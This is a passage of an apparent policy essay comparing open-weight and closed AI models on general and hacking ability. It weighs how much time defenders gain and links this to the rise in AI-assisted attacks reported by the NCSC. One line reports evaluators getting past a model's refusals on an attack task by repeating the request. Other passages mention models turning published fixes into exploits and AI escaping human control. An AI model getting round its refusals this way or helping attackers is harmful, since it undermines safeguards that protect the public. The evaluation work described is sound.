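Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that open models lagged in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, and Epoch found six to seven months in October. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that the lag differed depending on whether the questions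 were public.

| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

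The longer lag on private questions suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them to public questions. A three-month lag on general benchmarks may therefore understate how far behind Kimi is. The lag also grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

The hacking figures matter most to defenders. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated break-ins, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the long attack. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released in most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. AISI trusts the long-attack result less because it rests on fewer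 tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders fighting back.

Attackers who wait also pay less. At listed prices, a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

If open-weight models needed four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, defenders' head start would have ended between early August and early November 2026. But AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, so the head start may have lasted longer and may not be over.

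### Using the interval

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that although training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. If a model that can help a novice attack a power grid needs a giant data centre today, a laptop with a good graphics chip may be able to run one in a couple of years. Keeping such an ability from spreading would eventually require monitoring almost everyone who owns a computer.

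Toner therefore wants society to treat the first appearance of a dangerous ability as advance notice. Society could use the time to help power and water companies rework their security, to plan for recovery from large attacks, to screen orders for DNA and to stockpile protective equipment. Companies can lengthen that time by delaying the spread of a new ability for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability before any model has it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a related argument, that controlling which systems exist gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks good uses along with bad ones.

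This combines parts of the case for restriction with Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, and it makes the value of a delay depend on how people use it. Toner acknowledges that the interval may be too short, that several threats may arrive at once, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Toner also doubts that adaptation would help much against AI systems that escape human control.

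Six or seven months is a short time in software security. Suppose Mythos Preview found a flaw in its first month, people took another month to confirm and report it, and the maintainer used the full 90 days to fix it. That would take five months. Security researchers customarily wait about another 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix, which brings the total to nearly six and a half months. Defenders following the usual timetable would therefore finish at about the time attackers caught up.

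The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users is becoming more dangerous. Fixes to open-source code are often public before users receive the update, and they show where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Fixing more flaws gives attackers more of these clues, so defenders need to deliver updates faster as well as write more of them.

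AISI's and Epoch's measurements suggest that restricting a model gives defenders several months before open-weight models catch up in hacking, which was enough time for Mozilla to fix 271 flaws. The measurements don't support the harsher conclusion in Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already caught up enough to make restriction pointless. Uren is right, though, that restriction can't give defenders much more time unless developers of open-weight models hold back too.

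### The rise in attacks since September

By the autumn, defenders appeared to have used some of the time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were discovering.

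Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks, originally built for authorised security tests, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

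These two statements from November are compatible. Companies that make software were finding and fixing new flaws, while attackers broke in through old ones that the organisations running the software had never dealt with. Mythos Preview went mainly to the software companies. The organisations running the software needed instead to install updates, require a second proof of identity at login and keep proper records of network activity, all standard advice long before April 2026. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving long-standing weaknesses in place.

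Many organisations did not use their time well, and a longer delay might not have changed that. An organisation that has ignored an update for two years has no obvious reason to install it just because an AI company holds back a model for another six months. The many new fixes also give its technical staff more to install. For these organisations, money and pressure from governments or insurers would probably help more than a change in release dates.

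The evidence could also mean that Glasswing worked. If partners fixed the most dangerous new flaws, attackers would have had to use old ones, and there would be no record of the attacks this prevented. But attackers might have used the old flaws anyway because they were easier. Comparing break-ins through software that the partners scanned with break-ins through similar software that nobody scanned could show which explanation is right. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

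The cause of the rise is also unclear. It began in the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but the NCSC blames open-weight models, resold access and the hacking frameworks, one of which, Artex, was especially prominent. A popular free tool could increase attacks even if no model improved. Investigators may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks after a year of warnings. The resold access could include recent closed models, so the NCSC's account doesn't completely rule those models out as a cause.

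The harms in these cases, such as a lost chatbot, a fall in share prices or a break-in at a company, were all repairable. No company has yet released a model known to be capable of helping a novice start a pandemic or of escaping human control permanently. If each of the five releases (ChatGPT, R1, GPT-5, Mythos Preview and Fable 5) had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all five safely would still have been 59%.
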